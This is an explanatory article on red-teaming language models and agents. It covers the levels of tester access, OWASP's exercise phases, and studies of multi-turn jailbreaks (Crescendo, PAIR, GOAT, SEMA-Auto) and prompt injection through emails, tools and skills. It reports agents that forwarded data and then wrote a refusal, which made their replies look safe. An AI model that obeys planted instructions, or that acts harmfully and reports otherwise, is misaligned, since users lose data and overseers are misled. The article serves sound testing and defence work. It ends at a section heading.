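# Multi-step red teaming of AI systems: white-box and black-box testing, and how well it matches real attacks

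## What is AI red teaming, and what do white-box, black-box and multi-step mean?

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission and according to a plan, to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Most red teams now work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on agents, which are language models with tools that let them take actions such as sending messages, editing files and running code. The team tries to make the system produce something its developer has forbidden, leak private data or act against its user, and then reports which attacks worked so that others can fix the weaknesses. Developers also use the results when deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release, so that decision depends partly on what the red team could access and how it attacked.

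### From war games to language models

The "red" in red teaming goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the RAND Corporation, which ran Cold War simulations for the US government with red as the Soviet Union, and then to the National Security Agency, which had red teams work on classified computer systems in the 1980s. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon founded red-team units with the wider task of preventing groupthink by challenging their own side's assumptions, whether or not anyone played the enemy.

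Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the team at first looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning model. The term reached the public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON and thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University) wrote that autumn that the tasks ranged from persuading a model to give a wrong answer in mathematics to getting it to reveal a fake credit card number.

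A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. It can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red teaming is different. When they suspected that newer models had become more persuasive, no dataset existed for the risk they had in mind, so they connected a model to speech software and tried to build an automated telephone scammer. *Reality Check* (2025) makes the related point that red teaming, unlike a static benchmark, can simulate real use.

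Red teaming is closer to penetration testing. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a computer system and try to exploit them. A red team considers what a particular adversary would do, which may include phoning an employee. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) call this imitation of adversaries the defining feature of red teaming. A later CSET guide to red-teaming tools compares it to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone talking their way in gives it the personnel files.

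### One assistant, two attacks

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant, built on a language model, that can read, summarise and reply to their email. The assistant's developer has forbidden it to write messages in another person's name.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, an employee might ask an AI assistant for a fake note from the head of payroll, be refused, and then get the note by presenting the request as dialogue for a play. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many forbidden requests.

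Now suppose the employee does nothing wrong. A stranger sends an email containing a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the assistant to forward this week's invoices to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant reads the stranger's message and forwards the invoices. This is an indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, to turn the system against its user. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) compares this flaw to one that has troubled databases for decades.

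NIST distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by the attacker's position. A jailbreaker is the system's main user, while an injector is a third party who controls only a document or web page and whose victim is often the user. A red team testing for jailbreaks needs an account on the system and succeeds by getting it to produce a piece of text. Testing for injections may require only an email address, and success usually means getting the system to take an action. A good result on one test therefore gives little assurance about the other.

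The choice of exercise depends on the threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. CSET gives an example for an assistant much like this one. The attackers know something about the system and want private company data. The assistant can read and send email and open company files, and it may follow hidden instructions. If the attack succeeds, the company's finances or plans become public. Changing any part of the threat model changes the exercise. The actor need not be hostile, since Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

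### What the tester can reach

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned during training. As the model processes an input, it computes intermediate values called activations. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of one). Gradients, which are calculated separately, measure how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. Testers may have access to all of this information or none of it.

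| Access | What the tester has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, outputs only | Sends inputs and reads replies | Attacks written by hand, trial and error, attacks borrowed from other models |
| Black-box with probabilities | Also sees how likely the model rated each token | A search that can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt |
| Grey-box | Some extras: design documents, reasoning traces, fine-tuning (further training) through an interface, or safeguards switched off | Attacks aimed at a known safeguard; tests of the model apart from its filters |
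| White-box | Reads weights and activations, computes gradients | Calculating which change to an input brings a forbidden output closer |
| White-box with permission to alter | Also retrains the model or changes its activations as it runs | Bringing out abilities that safety training has only covered over |

Other papers divide the levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts reasoning traces and switched-off safeguards as black-box access and token probabilities as grey-box. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) counts token probabilities as black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) places fine-tuning with white-box access and adds a "de facto white-box" category, in which the tester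 can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy it. So readers can't tell from the label "black-box" alone whether an evaluation was run with safeguards on.

The levels of access are not strictly ordered either. NIST treats knowledge of a model and control over it as separate things. A customer of a public fine-tuning service, for example, can alter a model without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues also list information and time separately from model access, because two testers with the same access will find different things if one has the internal test reports and a month to work while the other has neither.

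A tester's level of access doesn't determine which method they use or how realistic the test is. A tester who has the weights may still just type prompts. Of the four families of attack that Nasr and colleagues use (gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human effort), only the gradient family needs the model's internals. Bullwinkel and colleagues repeat a saying from earlier research that real attackers don't compute gradients, and most commercial systems would not let them. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, every attacker has white-box access. Attacks can also transfer, meaning that an attack found on one system works on another, so an attacker can compute gradients on an open model and try the result on a closed one.

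A black-box test can also be unrealistic. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the results will necessarily match how the system behaves in practice. They match only if the tester has the same version and filters as customers, and sends no more queries than a real account could send before the provider closed it.

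### If the enemy knows the design

Computer security's standard answer to how much a tester should know about the defences comes from Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in a French military journal in January 1883. It sets out six requirements for a cipher that an army could rely on. The second is that the system, meaning the tables, code books and machines but not the key, must not need to be secret and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Kerckhoffs reasoned that too many people had to carry this apparatus and that it might be lost in any battle. The key could stay secret because the correspondents had to be able to change it at will.

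Applied to AI, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a filter is weak if it works only while its design stays secret. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for this point and assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. The analogy is loose because a language model has no obvious counterpart to a cryptographic key, a small secret that the owner can replace if it leaks. The principle is a good reason to tell testers how a safeguard works, but it doesn't establish whether they should also have the weights or how much real attackers know.

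The field distinguishes static tests from adaptive attacks. A static test is a fixed list of known attacks, run unchanged against every system. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular defence under test. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but a developer can pass one by blocking the attacks on the list. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Most of the 12 had let almost nothing through in their inventors' own tests.

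### Three meanings of multi-step

A multi-step attack is one that needs several dependent steps, so failure at one stops the rest. The steps can be quite different from each other.

A multi-step attack is called multi-turn when its steps are messages in one conversation. In Crescendo, the best-known design, the attacker starts with questions that look harmless and bases each new one on the model's last reply, until the model gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

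The steps can be actions with tools. To send the invoices away, the office assistant has to open the stranger's email, find the invoices, attach them and send the message. The attacker wrote only once, so the attack has a single conversational turn, but it fails if the assistant stops at any step.

The steps can also be defences that the attacker has to breach one after another. Commercial systems often have one program that screens the request, a model that may refuse it, and another program that screens the reply. Suppose each of these three layers lets through one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. NIST warns that filters built on language models may share failures with the models they guard. Testing each layer alone therefore cannot show how strong the whole system is.

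Real exercises mix these kinds. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the team first got an application to reveal the names of its internal functions, then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and finally ran the script to extract private user data.

### Counting successes

The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of goals that the attacker reaches. The two figures can differ greatly for the same system. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try, its ASR counted by attempts is 1 per cent. If the attacker gets 100 tries at each goal and needs only one to succeed, the ASR counted by goals is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

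Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. They define that probability with a threat model that specifies the criteria for success, the range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack. They give the example of one jailbreak method that scores 65 per cent and another that scores 40. These scores are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. Otherwise, comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one.

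Red teaming also needs a judge to decide whether each attack worked. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Formally, it is a function that takes the request and the response and returns 1 or 0. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge is only a proxy for the real criterion, and often a poor one. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that over half of the tools that could run tests included AI judges, but their documentation didn't discuss how reliable the scores were.

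### A disputed term

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition is far too vague to base regulation on. They examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early versions of Claude, and found no common scope, threat model or reporting standard. Broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Some testers were short of time and kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong. Feffer and colleagues accept red teaming as a useful umbrella term for many kinds of testing, but they consider it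 security theatre when it is offered as the answer to every safety concern.

Majumdar and colleagues instead complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to looking for flaws in finished models. They want red teams at seven stages of a system's life, starting with the decision about whether the problem needs AI at all. Sinha and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, would rather make AI red teaming part of the older practice of cybersecurity red teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or planning the engagement beforehand, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Opponents of a merger reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that borrowed procedures would stifle a young field.

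The criticism that red teaming is too narrow fits the research literature better than it fits some companies. By October 2024 Microsoft's team had, by its own account, run more than 80 operations, many of them against whole applications. The criticism that red teaming is vague is harder to answer, because it is based on what organisations chose to disclose, and outsiders have little other evidence. Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including whether the testers' resources realistically mirror those of the adversary.

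## How is a red-team exercise organised?

AI red teams are starting to get written procedures like those software-security testers have used for decades. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released a guide to red teaming generative AI in January 2025. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released in October 2026, divides an exercise into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the work in each phase when a draft went out for public comment in July 2026.

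### Agreeing on the exercise

Suppose the company with the email assistant hires a red team before giving the assistant to all its staff. In the planning phase, the company and the testers set objectives, choose people with the right skills and agree on what the testers may do. They start from a threat model, in which the attacker is a stranger who has only an employee's email address and wants the company's unpublished accounts.

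Google's AI red team begins in the same way, according to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026). After defining the attacker, the team works out the steps the attacker would need to take. It draws on recent research and on the Google groups that track real attackers to separate practical attacks from theoretical ones. Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, has found that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a model becomes part of a product that can act or read sensitive data. The scope for the email assistant should therefore include the mailbox, the company's files and the send function as well as the model.

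Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers also estimate how valuable each asset is and how likely it is to be attacked, so that they can focus their limited time on the worst risks. They find that AI researchers do this poorly. Critics complain, for instance, that jailbreak researchers don't ask whether an attacker could get the same material from a web search.

The two sides then write down the rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues propose that the host (the organisation whose system is under test) set the scope, name the attackers it cares about and specify what the testers should deliver. The host would also protect good-faith testers from legal action and let them publish their findings after a grace period. The testers would stay within the agreed limits and disclose weaknesses responsibly. Somebody also has to warn other companies that may have the same flaw. OpenAI patched a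 way to extract training data from its models after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

Google's rules confine its red team to systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. Testers may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They may never touch real customer data, even if they find a way to reach it, so they attack synthetic accounts instead. They keep a detailed log, which protects them and the live systems and helps the defenders (the "blue team") distinguish the exercise from a real attack. Some of these rules make the test less realistic, as Fabian and Rosenblatt acknowledge, since a real attacker could bribe an employee.

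Planners also decide how much access the testers get. A team that starts with only an email address can find out how far an outsider would get, but having the design documents reduces the time spent guessing. Some of Google's simulated attacks on AI require access to the company's internal systems, so its traditional red team may break into one first, and the AI specialists then continue from there. Outside evaluators usually have to negotiate for each kind of access.

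The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) starts earlier than OWASP, with the decision to launch an exercise. It gives a role to the manager responsible for developing and providing the system, and covers testing before and after release. Cost is also a factor in deciding whether to launch an exercise. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) puts the price of a hired team at between $25,000 for basic automated testing and $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system.

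### From reconnaissance to impact

In the reconnaissance phase, the testers gather information about the target's design and defences. For example, NeuralTrust describes working out which family of models a system uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. The testers then map every point where someone could reach or influence the system. For the email assistant, these might include message text, attachments, calendar invitations and shared files. The map also shows where data flows, which sources are treated as trusted and where the safeguards are. The testers compare the map with published lists of known threats to plan what to try.

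In the exploitation phase, testers carry out the attacks. Besides jailbreaks and prompt injections, the manual covers attempts to copy a model, to hide attacks in images or audio, and to poison a model's training data or the documents it looks up before answering. The testers of the email assistant might send it messages with hidden instructions and change the wording after each failure. Fabian and Rosenblatt compare this to manipulating a person. A conventional software exploit usually works every time on the same system, but the same instruction may fail on a model once and work the next time, so testers need to record how many times they tried.

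Next, the team checks whether the attack lasts and whether it can spread. An attacker who alters an agent's memory or tools may still influence it after the conversation ends. For example, the agent might store a false rule about where to send invoices and apply it the following week. The team also tries to push the system into actions it should not be able to take.

In the impact phase, the testers assess how much damage the attack could do. They establish which data they exposed and how many other systems or people the attack could reach, and then rate each finding on a consistent severity scale. They need this separate rating because a success rate counts every successful attack equally, whether the assistant forwarded a lunch invitation or the annual accounts.

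### Reporting, repair and retesting

The testers have to score the results in their report reproducibly. The manual uses the attack success rate and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. For detectors, it also uses recall, the share of real cases that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. The executives, engineers and compliance staff who read the report need different things from it. Google's team writes up its attacks as narratives and uses the activity log to compare what it did with what the blue team noticed.

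In the last phase of the manual's process, the team pairs every confirmed exploit with a way to detect it in future. The successful attack also becomes a regression test, which runs automatically when developers change the system and helps catch old flaws that return. But a regression test is a static test, so the assistant could pass by refusing the original message while still obeying a paraphrase. A proper retest needs new attacks as well. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) cites Microsoft's Phi-3 models, on which new techniques still worked after the company had put them through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

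Some flaws have no known repair. Programmers can often fix an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have made little progress in over a decade against images altered to fool classifiers. They recommend designs that stay safe even if the model fails. The company could, for instance, require an employee's approval before the assistant sends a file outside. Sinha and colleagues also want reports to distinguish a general class of weakness from the particular attack that exposed it, because blocking that attack may leave the general weakness in place. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the flawed copies.

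### Who does the work

Google and Microsoft divide the work differently. Google's AI red team concentrates on deliberate attackers, from governments to malicious insiders, and a separate group in its Trust and Safety department tests for abusive content. Microsoft's AI red team handles both. As Microsoft added AI to more products, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit for automating attacks. Microsoft has said more about its team's workload than Google, whose account gives no figures for exercises, flaws or repairs, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement finds more flaws.

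Employees know the product and can get inside access, but they also work under the organisation's pressures. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work, including company staff, outsourced testers and university researchers. More than half had under a year's experience. The interviews revealed resistance and inertia within organisations, and risks to vulnerable users that nobody noticed until after release. The sample is small, and the researchers found some participants through other participants, so the study can't show how common these problems are. It suggests that a company may set up a red team without giving it much influence.

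Domain experts can tell whether an answer is actually dangerous. Sinha and colleagues suggest chemists or virologists for tests involving weapons, and psychologists or sociologists for tests of a model's effect on its users. They also want organisers to limit testers' exposure to disturbing material and offer support afterwards. Crowds of lay testers have less specialist knowledge but more varied backgrounds and ideas, and some public competitions offer them prize money.

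Automated attackers can try far more variations than people can, but with PyRIT and similar toolkits, someone still has to choose the attacks and write the code that combines them. Dheekonda and colleagues built an agent to do this. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks, scores the results, labels their severity and writes the report. They say this reduces weeks of work to hours. Their company, Dreadnode, makes the product, and their case study covers only one model, Meta's Llama Scout.

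OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compared human-guided AI with autonomous AI in attacks on live computer targets. Both reduced the expertise an attack required, but neither eliminated it. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while human-guided attacks could be quieter. The targets were not AI systems, but noise matters in any exercise that also tests whether defenders notice the attack.

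### What the testers are told

Someone has to write the instructions for the attackers, whether those are people or programs. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much the wording matters. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions varied on thirteen dimensions.

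Four of these concern the text itself: how specific it is about the type of risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. Others concern the testers, including their expertise, their role in the workflow, their incentives and whether they work at the same time. The remaining five are the target, the limits on what testers may do, the method of evaluation, the required format for results, and the time or number of queries allowed. The exercises varied widely on all of them. One asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a risk and listed its subcategories. Some lasted thirty minutes and others two weeks. Human testers often received a list of forbidden actions, while automated attackers often got a role to play and an assurance that ethical limits didn't apply to them.

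The researchers took five real sets of instructions for human testers from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had a language model rewrite each set for three types of harm at three levels of detail. The types were physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy. The broadest version named only the type, such as physical harm. The next named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the narrowest added one specific example.

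This produced 45 sets of instructions. One model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them with PAIR, in which the attacker revises a prompt after seeing the target's reply. Five target models received the prompts, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. The rates below are shares of attacks.

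| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate | How the researchers studied it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, more narrowly, or with a specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% | Varied deliberately |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% | Measured afterwards |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% | Measured afterwards |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% | Measured afterwards |

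The dip in the middle of the first row is an average of different patterns across types of harm. For harm to autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. The success rate rebounded only for psychological harm, from 16.0 per cent at the middle level to 22.7 per cent at the narrowest. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, 13.9 per cent of physical-harm attacks succeeded under the broad instructions, but only about 5 per cent did under the two narrower versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while vaguer attacks avoid them.

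The researchers offer a similar explanation for the result on definitions. An example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition specifies what counts as harmful, which may trigger a refusal. The attacking model might hold back, or it might copy the definition's wording into its prompts and so alert the target. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and the effect itself is uncertain. The researchers compared only five source texts, some of which happened to contain definitions, rather than adding or removing definitions at random. Anything else that differed between those texts could have contributed. The effect was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The comparison of examples has the same design weakness, although the difference in success rates is about twice as large.

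The type of harm that organisers asked about in their instructions affected the result almost as much as the model they tested. The researchers estimated that switching the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and switching the target model by about 1.31. Increases of this size would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to roughly 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The two effects were similar partly because all five target models came from just two families, Mistral and GLM. The four features in the table explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the full statistical model explained about 10 per cent.

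The main patterns also appeared when a more capable commercial model was the attacker, though success rates were higher, and when it was the target, though they were lower. The patterns are therefore less likely to be specific to one weak attacker. People might still respond differently, because a human tester can ask the organisers what they meant, draw on personal experience or ignore a definition that gets in the way. No people took part as attackers, and the researchers say that simulations can't replace studies of human testers. The experiment also relied on one judge and examined only five of the thirteen dimensions.

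Even so, the findings are a good reason to publish the instructions along with the score. If a red team finds few psychological harms, the model may be safe in that respect, or the instructions may have directed the team towards other harms. If publishing the full text would help a real attacker, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions along the thirteen dimensions instead.

### One profession or two

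The early phases of the OWASP manual correspond closely to work that AI researchers seldom report. The review that Sinha and colleagues rely on came from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where several of them work. None of the AI papers in that review mentioned planning or scanning, included any vulnerability analysis, or reported exploiting the conventional software around a model. None of the cybersecurity papers attacked an AI component.

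The review covers only publications, and actual practice may be better than what is published. A paper that introduces a new jailbreak has little reason to discuss contracts, and Google's team does plan its exercises. But many testers learn their methods from published research, and in this sample the two groups wrote about different parts of the same systems.

Sinha and colleagues want to merge the fields mainly because attackers take whichever route is easiest. Someone after the company's accounts will use a stolen password if attacking the assistant doesn't work. Separate teams can also miss that a system is insecure even though each part passed its own test, or that it is secure despite a weak part because other controls contain the damage. Cybersecurity already has procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained collections of tools, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, whereas many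 AI red-teaming tools are research code that nobody regularly updates. It has also adapted to new technology before, including the internet and cloud computing. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly urges AI evaluators to build on four decades of software testing instead of starting again.

Opponents of a merger think AI is too different from other software to borrow its procedures. They want dedicated centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounty schemes with their own rules for people who report those flaws. Sinha and colleagues concede that AI failures are hard to predict and explain, that many have no patch, and that some of the harm falls on users or society, whereas traditional cyber red teams mostly consider harm to organisations. But they reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the software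 around it.

That reply is convincing for the email assistant, where a thief could use either, but less so for a chatbot that encourages a distressed user to harm themselves, because there may be no attacker to imitate and no system to break into. Sinha and colleagues would add psychologists to the combined team for such cases. Google has kept its specialist teams separate, but they share skills and run joint operations when an attack crosses from one area to another.

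## How is a multi-step attack simulated?

Most simulations of multi-step attacks use the same loop. An attacker, usually a language model, writes a message and the target answers. A judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the answer and the score to write its next message. The loop ends when the judge records a success or the attacker runs out of turns.

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, express the loop as an equation. Their attacker tries to get a model to explain how to commit financial crimes. After t turns, the conversation history is

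Hₜ = {(q₁, a₁), …, (qₜ, aₜ)}

where each q is a message from the attacker and each a is the target's answer. The attacker A then produces the next message:

qₜ₊₁ = A(r, Hₜ, φₜ)

Here r is the category of harm the attacker wants, and φₜ is the judges' feedback on the latest answer. The history is the state of the attack, because the attacker's next move and the target's answers both depend on everything said so far. A question that would fail as an opening message may therefore work as the fifth.

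Dimino and colleagues tried 989 prompts on nine open models. If a prompt failed as a single message, they ran the loop up to a fifth turn. Three judge models assessed each answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two judged it so. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, the most resistant model at the start, the share of prompts that succeeded rose from 53.3 per cent after one message to 76.3 per cent after two and 95.9 per cent after five. These figures are cumulative, so they could not fall. The starting rates were high partly because the researchers used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to tell the models to explain financial crime without moral judgement.

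### Who writes the next message, and how

To compare attack designs, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into five parts: the overall strategy, the method of writing messages, the judge, the method of rewriting a failed message, and the rule for deciding whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. Four well-known designs handle these parts differently.

PAIR, from October 2023, sends each revised prompt in a new conversation, so only the attacker has a record of the earlier attempts. PAIR can find a jailbreak in fewer than twenty queries.

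Crescendo, from April 2024, escalates gradually within one conversation, and both the attacker and the target have access to the earlier messages. If the target refuses, the attacker removes the refused message from the conversation and tries a different wording.

GOAT, which Meta researchers published in October 2024, gives the attacker model a list of known techniques. Before each message, the attacker model reasons about the target's last reply and chooses the next technique.

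X-Teaming, from April 2025, divides a simulated attack among several models. One writes a range of plans, another carries them out, a third scores the replies, and a fourth rewrites messages that aren't making progress. When a plan fails, the system can start again with a different one.

More recent designs train the attacker instead of relying on instructions. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) builds on the same team's earlier attacker, SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance and never reads the replies. SEMA-Auto reads each reply and decides whether the attack has succeeded. When the researchers trained this decision with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks, the model learned within one or two updates either to stop every time or never to stop. They solved this by first training it on conversations labelled with the right decision, then continuing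 to train that decision on labelled answers while reinforcement learning improved its messages.

The table shows the share of 159 forbidden requests that each design got answered in one attempt (a single conversation). The requests come from HarmBench, a standard test set.

| Target | Crescendo | GOAT | X-Teaming | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 17.6% | 52.8% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.8% | 7.5% | 37.7% | 66.7% |
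| GPT-5.4 | 9.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 38.4% |

The older designs hardly work on the newest model, so a tester who tried only those would miss its vulnerability to conversational attacks. SEMA-Auto had an advantage in the last three rows because Feng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of those models. An attacker trained only on a small Llama model could not break them. Training against a commercial model takes many queries, and a real attacker's account might not stay open that long.

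Newer designs don't always do better under equal conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested five designs with the same limit of ten messages and no restarts, and counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. Crescendo, the oldest of the five, did best on three of the four targets. On GPT-5, X-Teaming had a higher success rate than Crescendo, at 25.2 per cent compared with 18.3 per cent. The judge alone can change a result substantially. Foot-In-The-Door, a design that asks for slightly more at each turn, scored 86.8 per cent on GPT-4o with its own judge but 17.6 per cent when all three judges had to agree.

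Feng and colleagues also point out that when a judge is inside the loop, the attack stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so every extra turn is another chance for the judge to mistake a failed reply for a success. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of failed replies, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed within ten turns about 40 per cent of the time. A separate judge that checks the final reply can catch many of these false successes.

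### From messages to actions

Testers can check the effects of an agent's actions as well as what it wrote. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and testers can reset these simulations to any chosen state. Its automated attacker starts with a malicious goal and a program that checks whether the goal has been achieved.

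The attacker first searches its memory for past attacks on similar goals, including failures. It then plants its instructions in the user's request, a tool's description, a "skill" (a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job), or content such as an email. It can also combine several of these. The target agent carries out its task in the simulated services, and the checking program inspects the result, for example by looking for an unauthorised payment in the PayPal records.

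If the attack fails, a second judge reads the log to find out why. The attacker can then try another location if the agent never saw the planted text, or a better disguise if the agent saw it and refused. The loop runs up to ten times.

Checking the services catches failures that a judge reading only the agent's reply would miss. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software frameworks often carried out the harmful action and then wrote a refusal, so their replies looked safe even though the data had already gone.

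Chen and colleagues collected 3,876 successful attacks and ran them against eight combinations of framework and model. When a third party planted the instructions, success rates ranged from 17.7 per cent for OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 to 55.7 per cent for Google's framework running Gemini 3 Pro. When the user was the attacker, they ranged from 26.9 per cent for Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59.6 per cent for OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers call Claude Code the most robust under both threat models, but planted instructions succeeded against it 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for OpenClaw running GPT-5.5. The framework also affected success rates. With GPT-5.2, planted instructions worked 46.7 per cent of the time in OpenAI's framework and 35.6 per cent in OpenClaw.

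These rates measure how well attacks transfer from one agent to others. The automated attacker developed its attacks against a stand-in agent running GPT-5.1, and the researchers replayed only the successful ones, unchanged, on the other agents. An attacker who adapted to each agent would probably do better. The rates also exclude the goals that the attacker failed to achieve against the stand-in.

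*X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for harm that can arise when a user makes an innocent request. It simulates a personal agent with access to 914 tools across 30 services. For each tool, a red-teaming model lists what the tool needs before it can run, what it changes and what harm could follow. The model then links two tools whenever the first could supply something the second needs. For example, a tool that creates a document supplies the file that a file-sharing tool needs.

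To build a test, the system starts from a tool that could cause harm and follows the links backwards at random to produce a chain of up to a dozen steps. It then invents a situation in which an ordinary request could lead the agent along that chain. In one case, the user asked the agent to settle a billing dispute and send a summary to the billing team. The agent gathered the customer's contact details, purchases and refunds from several services and posted them in a Slack channel that an outside debt-collection company could read. When a chain causes harm, the system swaps some less important tools to find variants. When a chain gets stuck, the system identifies what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps.

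A scenario counted as harmful only if two judge models agreed that harm had occurred. Of 250 scenarios, 7.6 per cent were harmful with Claude Opus 4.8, 18.0 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.6 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6 per cent with GLM-5.2. The average was 19.2 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for STAC, an earlier method in which a language model proposes the chains itself.

The choice of judge made a large difference here too. If a verdict of harm from either judge had been enough, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been 50.0 per cent. As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol found harm in 23.6 per cent of its own runs, while the other judge, Claude Opus 5, found it in 46.0 per cent. Claude Opus 5 was the harsher judge of every target except Claude Opus 4.8. The judges may have been lenient towards models from their own developer, but each target had only one run, which is too little evidence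 to be sure.

### Attacking one safeguard at a time

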